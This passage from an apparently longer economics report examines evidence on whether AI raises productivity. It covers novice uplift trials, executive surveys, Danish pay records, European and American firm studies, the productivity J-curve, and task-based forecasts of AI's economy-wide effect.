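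Tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, which uses economically valuable work tasks, come closer to ordinary jobs. But Merali points out that they too grade what the model produces alone. In Merali's own experiment, scores for the model's output alone rose while the quality of people's finished work stayed flat.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Physical work adds a step between a model's answer and a result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on tasks without that step, having them answer biology questions and solve coding problems at a computer. Those with language models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with ordinary internet access, and on many of the tests they came close to experts or beat them. The paper describes the novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, and their accuracy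 was about 3.4 times as high.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied this question in a real laboratory. People with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble a process virologists use. The researchers randomly assigned them to have access to language models or only to the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results.

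About 5% of the people with language models completed the whole process, compared with about 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but it found nothing like the threefold improvement at the computer. The models could explain a procedure, but the novices had to carry it out, and manual skill is hard to learn from text. A better model might give clearer explanations without improving the novices' manual skill.

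### When nobody does the work by hand

Uplift stops being a useful measure when AI does nearly all the work. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

Calculating uplift requires knowing how long mathematicians would have taken without AI, which can't be measured for a problem that nobody had solved. Someone might have found a proof within months, or nobody might have found one this century. METR can time several engineers on a two-hour software task, but it can't get a comparable time for a question that specialists have already failed to answer.

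The time with AI is equally hard to define. It could be the minute someone spent on the prompt, or the weeks other mathematicians need to understand the proof. If the work would have taken five years without AI rather than fifty, the uplift is a tenth as large, even though the model did the same thing.

Success rates don't have this problem. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, and a later model could attempt the same list, minus any problems solved since. Researchers could also record how much computing each proof took and how many hours people spent checking it. People still do the checking, so a trial could measure how much AI speeds it up.

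## Do firms that use AI become more productive?

Most companies now use AI, but few executives think it has made their company more productive. Studies that try to isolate AI's effect have produced different results, partly because they measure different things. Research on European companies found a 4% gain in output per worker, while research on Danish workers found no change in pay or hours. An American study found faster hiring at the companies that spent most on AI, but it didn't measure productivity.

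### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the companies used some form of AI, a category that included robots and autonomous vehicles. The most common use was generating text with a language model, at 41%. Most executives (89%) said AI had made no difference to their sales per employee over the past three years. The February abstract gave this share only as "over 80%".

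The 89% appears to include companies that don't use AI. If none of those companies reported an effect, about 16% of the companies that use AI did.

Executives chose among five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. The researchers calculated an average by counting a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gives a gain of 0.29% over three years. This method probably underestimates the gain, because a company that gained 30% is counted as 7.5%, and an executive who suspects a gain of 0.5% may well answer "no impact".

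The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years. Americans expected 2.3%, and Germans and Australians 0.9%. Even so, 60% of all executives expected no effect.

Executives know their company's sales, staff numbers and AI bill, and they can partly predict their own business. In the survey data, companies whose executives had forecast ten percentage points more sales growth than others later grew about five points more. But researchers can check a sales forecast a year later, while a claim about AI's effect depends on what would have happened without AI. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on tasks they had just finished, and executives have to judge it across a whole company.

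Other executives were more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found labor productivity gains that varied by sector.

### Why light use produces a small gain

The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed personally used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, counting those who never used it. American employees averaged about 1.8 hours. Suppose someone uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and gets twice as much done in that time. They would produce as much as in 41.5 hours without AI, a gain of only 3.75%.

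If *h* is the number of hours with AI, *H* the length of the week, and *k* how many times as much the person produces in an hour with AI, then:

gain = *h*(*k* − 1) ÷ *H*

| Hours with AI in a 40-hour week | 1.5 times the output in those hours | Twice the output | Four times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1.9% | +3.75% | +11% |
| 5 | +6% | +12.5% | +37.5% |
| 20 | +25% | +50% | +150% |

These figures are uplift on new tasks, so the gain in value is probably smaller.

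A 3.75% gain is hard to detect in yearly sales. A company with 100 employees and sales of $200,000 per employee would take in an extra $750,000, but it could also win or lose that much with a single contract. If the yearly change in sales per employee varied between companies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to AI, a researcher would need about 450 companies that use AI and 450 that don't for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.75% gain. Detecting a 1% gain would take more than 6,000 companies in each group.

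Hours of use are a less informative measure for agents, which can work all afternoon on ten minutes of instructions. If each hour of use produced ten hours' worth of work, 1.5 hours of use a week would raise output by 34%, an increase executives would probably notice.

### Productive firms adopt first

Companies that use AI tend to be more productive, but many were already more productive before they adopted it. Yotzov and colleagues found that British companies were more likely to use AI if they were larger, more productive or better paying. Such companies can more easily afford to experiment, and their staff may be better at judging new tools. A company can also succeed first and use the profits to pay for AI, which economists call reverse causation. Microsoft's rollout of coding agents raised a similar problem, because engineers may have tried an agent when they had more code to write.

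Suppose one company sells $220,000 per employee and another sells $200,000. The first adopts AI and the second doesn't, and two years later both sell 5% more per employee. The company using AI appears 10% more productive, although AI had no effect. Comparing their growth instead of their levels correctly shows no effect here, but it would mislead if the first company had been growing faster before it adopted AI.

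*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) shows how much difference this correction can make. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Those who used chatbots without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

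By December 2024, chatbot users' pay and hours had changed no differently from those of non-users. The confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also showed no difference in total hours worked. The method could detect some differences, since it found that users had moved into new occupations more often.

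The study measures pay and hours, not output, which is its main limitation as evidence on productivity. The researchers had company revenue data only up to 2022. A company could have produced 5% more with the same staff on the same pay, and the increase wouldn't appear in these records. The comparison would also miss any effect AI had on users and non-users alike, though 99.5% of non-users said AI hadn't affected their pay.

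### European firms and their American counterparts

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, does estimate productivity, using data on more than 12,000 non-financial companies in the European Union and the United States. A European company's decision to adopt AI may depend on how well it is already doing, so the researchers instead used how many similar American companies had adopted AI, which the European company doesn't control. The researchers matched companies on sector, size, investment intensity and other characteristics, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*.

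Economists call this an *instrumental variable*. Suppose European companies whose American counterparts often use AI are 20 percentage points more likely to use it themselves, and are 0.8% more productive. If AI is the only reason they are more productive, the additional fifth of companies that use it must account for the whole difference, so AI raises productivity by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4% at a company that adopts it. These inputs are invented, but 4% is the effect the paper reports. It found no short-run job losses, and the gains were mostly in medium and large companies.

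The weak point is the assumption that AI alone explains why European firms are more productive in sectors where American companies adopt it. American companies in a sector may adopt AI because demand there is growing worldwide, or because the sector already has good data and software. Their European counterparts would then be more productive even without AI. Matching firms on size and investment reduces this problem, but researchers can't fully test whether it is gone.

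The paper also attributes the gain to *capital deepening*, or more equipment or software per worker. As with Bob's excavator, some of the 4% gain may just cover the cost of that extra capital.

The executives' answers average out to a gain of 0.29% across all companies, which implies a gain of about 0.4% for those that use AI, a tenth of the European estimate. Executives may overlook a gain of 4%, and the European estimate may include the effects of other advantages that AI users have. The true average could easily lie between the two.

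### Heavy spenders in the United States

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, combined records of what 21,559 American businesses paid for AI with data on their workforces. The payment records came from Ramp, which handles company cards and bills and employs two of the three researchers. The workforce data came from Revelio Labs, which compiles it from online professional profiles and employs the third. A business counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

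Among firms that adopted AI, the third that spent the most per employee, about $34 a month on average, had 10.2% more staff over the next two years than the comparison group. The rest spent about $3 per employee and showed no detectable change. Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, cites a *Financial Times* report on these results and notes that they don't prove AI caused the hiring.

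The heavy spenders were already growing quickly. In the year before adoption, the median heavy spender increased its staff by 8.9%, compared with 1.6% among companies that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared adopters with companies that hadn't started yet but would later spend at a similar level. These future adopters probably resemble current adopters more than companies that never adopt do.

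This still doesn't explain why a company adopted AI when it did. A start-up that has just raised money might buy AI subscriptions and hire 20 people in the same month. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the others. Among heavy spenders, staff numbers differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months checked before adoption. If the groups had been following the same trend, chance would produce such a difference in about one month in twenty. The estimated gain is therefore partly suspect. It also came mainly from the information sector.

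Even if AI caused all of the hiring, the study wouldn't show that it raised productivity. A company that goes from 50 employees to 55 while its sales rise from $10 million to $11 million still sells $200,000 per employee. Rapid hiring is some evidence that AI hasn't made these companies want fewer employees. We would need sales or output data to tell whether each employee produces more.

### Where the saved time goes

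Workers can save time without their company producing more. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked chatbot users what they did with the time they saved, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Idleness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the missing gain in output, although people may be reluctant to tell a national statistics office about their breaks.

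AI also creates new work. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about one user in six had taken on new tasks because of them. Across all workplaces, 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the organization. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten still had extra work because of AI, mostly because students used it. This work can offset part of the time that AI saves, though some of it may bring benefits later.

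Quality can also improve without increasing sales. If Nadia's claims reports become clearer but her insurer charges the same for its policies, sales per employee don't change until the clearer reports attract or keep customers.

Competition can pass the gain from AI on to customers through lower prices. Suppose a design agency used to finish ten projects a year per employee at $10,000 each. AI doubles the number of projects, but rival agencies use AI too, so the price falls to $5,000. The agency's output has doubled, but it still takes in $100,000 per employee. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales, which should count the extra projects, but an executive thinking of revenue would report no change.

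Competition can also make AI look more useful than it is. If an adopter increases its sales by 5% by taking them from a rival of the same size, its sales end up about 10% higher than the rival's, but the industry's total sales stay the same. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same market would count that gap as a productivity gain.

### How companies describe the obstacles

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies discussing productivity on earnings calls increasingly mention AI, although its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Executives have a reason to impress investors on these calls, so the trend is better evidence of what companies want to say than of what AI has done for them.

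In private, some of them are less confident. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner for human resources executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had got for it. Others thought they would have to redesign whole workflows to benefit from AI. Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter, which hosted the dinner, told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Nadia's company has a similar problem when her reports wait for a lawyer's signature.

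Legal risk is another obstacle. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies stop a project if they think they might be liable. A bank may worry, for example, that an agent will use a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth.

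These explanations are plausible, but they also serve the interests of the people who give them. Consultants sell help with reorganizing companies, and AI companies would rather blame their customers' habits than their own products. A company that gained little because its AI tool was unreliable might describe the problem in much the same way.

Peck also reports a harsher verdict from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside technology. He cites flat revenue per worker and profit margins at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. This rules out a large, general rise in either measure. But revenue per worker might have fallen without AI, and a gain as small as the one executives reported would look flat on a chart.

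### What a flat result implies about the models

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues can't distinguish between a useless model and a useful one that people seldom use. If AI were useless, nearly all executives would report no effect. If it doubled people's output for an hour and a half a week, sales per employee would rise by at most 3.75%, and most executives would probably still report no effect. The survey is much better evidence against a large effect. If AI had already made the typical company 20% more productive, far more than one executive in ten would have noticed.

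Light use explains the Danish results less easily. Someone who saves an hour in an eight-hour day could do about 14% more work, but people who reported such savings had no detectable rise in pay. They may have overestimated the time they saved, they may have spent it on less valuable work, or their employers may have kept the benefit. Only the first explanation would lower an estimate of what the chatbots could do.

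These studies also cover older models. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before agents were in wide use. The executives reported on three years that began around the release of ChatGPT, so a tool that became useful in the autumn of 2025 had only a few months to affect their firms' sales.

Companies where people already work with agents for most of the day would provide a stronger test. If staff say that AI doubles their output for 20 hours a week, the company should be producing up to 50% more. If its output stayed flat for a year, even after researchers allowed for lower prices, better quality and delays elsewhere in the company, the staff would almost certainly be wrong about how much AI was helping them.

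## Why might measured productivity lag behind a useful technology?

Useful technologies have often taken decades to raise measured productivity. Companies have to reorganize their work before they gain much, and while they do, the statistics include the hours they spend but not the value of the new methods they create. AI may be following the same path. But a technology that never raises productivity could produce the same figures in its early years, so it takes other evidence to show that AI's gains are only delayed.

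### Computers and electric motors

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in *The New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The Solow paradox takes its name from this remark.

Computers were only just becoming common in the late 1980s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only then, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. The share had been half as large ten years earlier. US labor productivity later grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, before slowing to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016.

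The economic historian Paul David found a similar delay with electricity. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one central source. The first factories to adopt electricity did so mainly to cut power costs. The larger gains came when managers gave every machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and run assembly lines. At least half of American factories had no electricity until 1919, about thirty years after the shift to alternating current began. Established companies were slow to change partly because they were so good at the old way of working.

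Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson compare the computer era with the era of electric motors and combustion engines. Productivity growth was slow for about 25 years after those engines and motors arrived, sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932, and then averaged 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. In the computer era, growth has also been slow, sped up and slowed again, and AI could bring a second speedup. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on two cases and the growth of the 1930s was partly a recovery from the Great Depression.

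Evidence from individual companies is firmer. A 2003 study by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which the 2019 paper cites, found that companies gained little from computers in the first year and that the benefit peaked after about seven years. Companies that installed large planning systems almost always spent several times more on training and redesigning their work than on the hardware and software. If coding agents followed the same pattern, a company that bought them in 2025 would see the full benefit around 2032.

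### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson first presented their paper in 2017, when image-recognition software had just overtaken people on a standard test. Meanwhile, productivity growth had fallen in the United States and in 28 of the 29 other countries they checked. They considered four explanations for this.

The hopes for AI might be false. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and passenger jets no longer fly faster than sound. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve artificial intelligence within a generation.

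A few companies might also be capturing the gains while others waste effort trying to get a share. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, in which one company's gain is largely another's loss. The gap between the best companies and the average had indeed widened in many industries. But uneven gains would still raise total productivity unless the waste cancelled them, and there was little evidence that the waste was that large.

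A third possibility is that people already enjoy the benefits and the statistics miss them. Smartphones and social networks take up hours of people's time but cost them little, so they add little to GDP. But statistics have always missed some benefits, so this could explain a slowdown only if the missed benefits had grown. Four studies with different methods and data found that they had not grown nearly enough.

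Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson favor the explanation that the gains are delayed. They call AI a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Such technologies require the most reorganization, so their gains should take the longest to appear. On this account, the excitement about AI is justified even though the poor productivity figures are accurate.

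### What free AI is worth to the people who use it

The third explanation may apply more to chatbots than it did to earlier software. Suppose someone pays an accountant $300 for a tax return one year and uses a free chatbot the next. If the chatbot does the job equally well, that person is $300 better off. But GDP doesn't rise, and it falls if the person saves the $300.

Brynjolfsson and others have proposed a measure called GDP-B, which values free services by what they are worth to consumers. One way to estimate this is to ask people how much money they would want in return for giving up a service for a month. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) lists GDP-B among several attempts to capture the value of free services that the accounts miss.

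To see how large the omission might be, suppose 100 million Americans would each want $25 a month to give up free chatbots. The total would be $30 billion a year, or only about 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy. Even ten times that amount would be only 1%. These figures are invented, and what people say they would accept can be far from what they would really accept.

Benefits of this kind also don't show up in the statistics later. If chatbots stay free, GDP will miss their value in 2036 just as it does now. By contrast, a delayed gain should eventually appear as higher sales or lower costs.

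### The productivity J-curve

The work of reorganizing creates things of value, such as trained staff, cleaned-up data or a better procedure. The accounts record much of this *intangible investment* as an ordinary cost. By 2017, for example, companies had invested about $80 billion in self-driving cars over three years, but hardly any of those cars were on the road. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that this investment alone lowered measured US labor productivity by about 0.1% a year.

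Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned the idea into a correction for total factor productivity. A simple version starts from everything the economy produces, including what the accounts miss:

*Y* + *zI* = *F*(*A*, *K*, *H*, *L*)

*Y* is the output that statisticians count. *I* is unmeasured intangible investment and *z* is its price, so *zI* is the output they don't count. Both kinds of output are produced with ordinary capital *K*, labor *L* and the intangible capital *H* that earlier investment built up. *A* is true productivity.

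Write *g*( ) for a growth rate. Statisticians who don't know about *I* and *H* calculate productivity growth as the growth in counted output minus the contributions of ordinary capital and labor:

measured growth = *g*(*Y*) − *k* × *g*(*K*) − *l* × *g*(*L*)

The weights *k* and *l* are what capital and labor earn as shares of counted output. A correct calculation adds the growth of the missing output and subtracts the contribution of the missing input:

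true growth = measured growth + *i* × *g*(*I*) − *h* × *g*(*H*)

Here *i* is the value of intangible investment relative to counted output, and *h* is what intangible capital earns, also relative to counted output. The error is therefore:

measured growth − true growth = *h* × *g*(*H*) − *i* × *g*(*I*)

When a new technology arrives, companies have little intangible capital, and their investment in it climbs steeply. Productivity statistics don't fully count this investment as output, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the capital it built keeps producing. The statistics then count the output but not all the capital used to produce it, so measured growth is too high. Once neither the investment nor the capital is growing, the error disappears, even if companies still own a great deal of intangible capital.

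The 2019 paper includes figures for an invented economy. Putting some of them into the equation gives these errors:

| Period | Intangible investment | Intangible capital | Error in measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80, up 433% | 105, up 320% | 0.6 points too low |
| 3 | 160, up 100% | 265, up 152% | About zero |
| 6 | 220, down 12% | 955, up 30% | 0.3 points too high |
| 12 | 0 | 1,275, unchanged | Zero |

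On a chart, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. Ten of them spend one year redesigning the firm's processes, then return to their old jobs. The new processes raise output by $300,000 a year for four years, then become obsolete. The redesign cost $1 million in lost output, so the firm earns a return of just under 8% a year, about what an ordinary investment might pay.

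| | Before | Year of the redesign | Each of the next four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers producing goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Counted output | $10 million | $9 million | $10.3 million |
| Value of the process they built | – | $1 million | – |
| Output that the new process adds | – | – | $0.3 million |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| True total factor productivity | 100 | 100 | 100 |

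Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 14%, while true productivity doesn't change. In the first year, the ten workers produce something as valuable as the goods they would have made, but nobody counts it. In the later years, the extra 3% comes from an input that nobody counts. Output per worker really is 3% higher then, just as Bob's two workers dug more with an excavator, but the firm gave up goods in the first year to get that gain.

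If the new process had raised output by 15% instead, roughly 3 percentage points would have repaid the investment and the other 12 would have been a true gain in productivity.

If the redesign fails and the ten workers produce nothing of use, counted output in that year is still $9 million and measured productivity still falls by 10%, but this time the fall is real. An outsider who sees only the first year's accounts can't tell the successful firm from the failed one.

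### Estimating investment that nobody records

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use share prices to look for the missing investment. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and trains its staff to use them, its balance sheet shows only the computers. Investors who expect the training to pay off should value the firm at more than its balance sheet shows. A 2002 study found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $10 of market value.

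With such a ratio, the correction takes a convenient form:

true growth − measured growth = (*q* − 1) × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

The correction to measured productivity growth depends heavily on *q*, the market value that goes with each dollar of recorded investment, which comes from stock market data. Suppose software investment's share of output, *s*, is 2%, and this investment grows five percentage points faster than capital. If *q* is 10, measured productivity growth is 0.9 points a year too low. If *q* is 3, it is only 0.2 points too low.

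Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) conclude that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they included the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software. This large correction built up over decades. If it raised growth as much before 2004 as afterwards, it would not explain why growth then slowed.

Bounfour and colleagues repeated the exercise with listed companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated US productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software alone, and by up to 1.6 points because of software, research and the cost of reorganizing combined. The error was much smaller in the other four countries. They suggest this is because European and Japanese firms rely on American software and have been reluctant to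 reorganize. If so, a country that doesn't make the investment can avoid the dip but should also miss the later gain.

When estimates implied negative intangible investment, Bounfour and colleagues treated them as errors and replaced them with the average for all five countries, which was positive. For some countries and assets, their method was therefore almost certain to find missing investment, even if there was none. The American estimates were positive without this replacement.

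Neither study covers generative AI. In a more recent estimate, Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio credit software and AI-related capital with about half of US labor productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, according to *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026). That figure combines AI with ordinary software, on which companies were already spending heavily before ChatGPT, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

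### Factories that adopted AI

The most direct evidence for a dip followed by a gain comes from American manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected data with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. Factories that began to use AI became less productive at first, but early adopters later grew faster than others on average.

Some of the causes were visible inside the factories, where adopters had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues therefore attribute the early losses to costly adjustment, and "not just mismeasurement". Unlike in the example of the firm with 100 workers, where true productivity never fell, some of the loss in these factories was real, so better statistics would have shrunk the dip without removing it.

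The later gains went only to companies that survived the early losses. Suppose ten equal factories adopt AI, two close, and the other eight increase their output by 10%. A study of the survivors would report a 10% gain, even though total output fell by 12%. McElheran and colleagues state that the stronger growth depends on getting through the first phase, but a manager deciding whether to adopt AI doesn't know whether the company will survive that phase.

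Selection into AI may be less of a problem here than in other company studies. In the companion paper *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, although its size and management practices did. Only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021. The most common reasons for not using it were cost and the lack of a suitable task.

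Both papers are about industrial AI from before ChatGPT. A factory that installs robots has to stop and rearrange a production line, while an office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. The office might see a smaller dip in productivity, but it might gain less if it never reorganizes its work.

### The case against waiting

The economist Robert Gordon argues slow growth is normal and the fast decade after 1995 was the exception. He thinks digital technology has done less for living standards than running water, electricity, cars and washing machines did. A family can install running water only once, so there is no reason to expect another gain of that size just because a new technology is impressive.

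Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson reply that past growth is a poor guide to future growth. Since 1948, when US labor productivity grew one percentage point faster than usual over a decade, it grew on average less than 0.1 points faster than usual over the next. Growth in one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next. This is a fair answer to anyone who simply extends the recent trend, but it gives no reason to expect a recovery. The data also cover fewer than seven non-overlapping decades, too few to rule out a moderate link.

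According to a summary by Bounfour and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2014 that slower US productivity growth came mainly from falling manufacturing employment rather than from digital technology. If that is right, the computer era is a weaker precedent than it seems. Falling employment also makes productivity figures harder to interpret. If a factory goes from 100 workers making 1,000 machines to 70 workers making 770, its output per worker rises by 10%, but it makes 23% fewer machines. A test for delayed gains from computers should therefore look for growth in total output as well as in output per worker.

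Hazan reports a third view, from the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who thinks the J-curve is an incomplete explanation. The gains from personal computers and the internet lasted barely a decade and went mostly to the United States. Frey blames institutional problems, such as slow regulators and a decline in new businesses, for ending the gains early. If he is right, waiting would not be enough, because countries could make the investment and still see the gains fade.

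Economists study electricity and computers because those technologies succeeded, which biases the historical comparison. Supersonic passenger jets also began with great promise and little economic effect, but their effect never grew. Because both successful and failed technologies can start slowly, a slow start is weak evidence that AI will succeed.

### Can anyone test the delay?

Someone who believes in the delay can explain any disappointing figure by assuming enough unmeasured investment. If measured productivity grows by 1% and they think the true figure is 3%, they can solve the equation for the intangible investment that would make up the difference. Used this way, the equation can't be wrong, and it provides no evidence about AI. The executives' reports of no effect are equally consistent with a long delay and with a useless technology.

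Unmeasured investment can hide only so much, however, because producing it takes working time. Suppose AI has made the economy 10% more productive and none of the gain is visible. For every $100 of counted output, people must then be producing $10 of uncounted intangible assets. If those assets are worth what they cost, producing them takes one working hour in eleven, or about 3.6 hours of a 40-hour week. That is twice the total time American employees spent using AI, according to the executive survey of late 2025. Some of the redesign work might be done without AI, and some assets may be worth more than they cost. Even so, unmeasured investment could plausibly hide a gain of 1% or 2%, but hardly one of 10%.

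Companies could test this directly by recording the hours their staff spend on training and redesign separately from running costs. Hazan cites a study by the software company Workday, which found that 37% to 40% of the time AI seems to save goes on reviewing and correcting its output. If people have to check every report for as long as they use the AI, that checking is a running cost and won't produce a later gain.

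Share prices are a less reliable check because they reflect investors' hopes. Suppose a company has $100 million of computers and a market value of $500 million. The method counts the other $400 million as intangible assets. If the share price halves, the estimate drops to $150 million, even if employees are as well trained as before. High profits from a lack of competition would also raise the estimate. Excitement about AI would therefore make the missing investment look large whether or not companies had built anything useful.

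The 2018 paper proposes a test: a technology doesn't count as general-purpose, at least not yet, if investment in it generates no significant intangible assets. This would rule out a minor technology, but not an expensive mistake, because companies might spend years reorganizing around a tool that never pays off, and investors might approve.

A better test would follow companies over time. Researchers would measure spending on training and redesign in one year, then predict that the companies that spent the most will grow faster by a certain date. McElheran and colleagues' study comes closest, since it observed both the costs and the later growth. For chatbots and agents, it is too early to check such a prediction.

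### New models every few months

Companies that redesign their work around AI get a better model within months, whereas factory owners who installed electric motors could expect the technology to stay much the same while they rebuilt. This difference could make the lag in measured productivity either shorter or longer for AI.

Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that AI will take five to eight years to appear in productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer founded an AI company, Collective[i], and reports that its customers often choose the wrong approach but correct it within weeks. This is the impression of someone with a stake in AI, based on a self-selected group of customers. Still, there are good reasons to expect a shorter delay. Software can reach new users without factories being rebuilt, and companies may need to reorganize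 less around a more capable model. For example, if an agent can work with a company's messy files, the company doesn't need to clean them up first.

On the other hand, new models can make earlier investments worthless. The firm with 100 workers needed its new process to last four years. If a better model makes the process obsolete after two, the firm earns back only $600,000 of its $1 million. If it then keeps ten people on redesign permanently, its other 90 workers will produce $9 million, plus the $600,000 that the two latest redesigns add. Measured productivity would stay 4% below its starting point for as long as the models kept changing.

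A sensible manager would wait for the technology to settle before investing. Measured productivity would then neither dip nor rise, and staff would use each new model only for tasks that fit the old way of working. The value of investing now depends on which investments remain useful when the model changes. A prompt that corrects one model's tendencies may be useless a year later, but a company that has organized its records or removed an unnecessary approval step will benefit with any model.

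## What do national statistics show, and what did task studies predict?

US output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about 1.4% a year over the decade to 2025. Economists disagree about how much of the improvement comes from AI, and no study has convincingly isolated its contribution. Forecasts based on task studies differ too widely to answer the question. AI's total effect over ten years is less than 1% in one of the best-known forecasts and about 17% in another, although both use the same theorem.

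### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists usually use Hulten's theorem to forecast national productivity gains from savings on individual tasks. Under the theorem, a small change raises total factor productivity by roughly the share of economic activity that a technology affects times the saving on that activity. If writing reports like Nadia's accounts for 2% of all costs in an economy and AI makes it a quarter cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% less labor and capital.

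The theorem assumes that competition has already put workers and machines where they are most valuable. Moving a few of them to other work then adds almost nothing, so only the direct saving counts. The approximation is less accurate when the saving is large.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used this reasoning to forecast AI's effect over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four inputs:

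0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with tasks worth 20% of GDP and would be profitable to use for 23% of those. It would cut labor costs on the profitable tasks by 27%, and labor makes up 53.5% of the value of the work. Total factor productivity would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 27% is the midpoint between two early results: Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's first estimate of a 14% gain in customer support, and the 40% cut in writing time that Noy and Zhang found. The forecast therefore assumes that AI in 2034 will save no more on a task than the systems in those studies did. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the tasks in these studies were easy for AI to learn. Hazan cites the lower estimate of 0.53%.

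Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic made a much higher forecast in 2025 from conversations with Claude. People regularly used Claude for kinds of task that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages. An AI model estimated from the conversations that Claude cut the time for these tasks by 80%, which makes people five times as fast:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

The logarithm replaces the simple product because the product is an approximation that is too inaccurate for an 80% saving. The logarithm assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task when it gets faster, so they do five times as much of it. If they did no more of it than before, Amdahl's law would give 1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11/5), a gain of only 9.6%. Almost half of the forecast gain therefore depends on the value of extra work that people would do only because AI had made it faster.

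### Why the forecasts are so far apart

| Input | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activity affected | 20% × 23% = 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Saving, as it enters the formula | 0.27 | ln 5 = 1.61 | 6.0 |
| Labor's share of the value | 53.5% | Not applied | 1.9 |
| Total gain | 0.66% | 17.7% | 27 |

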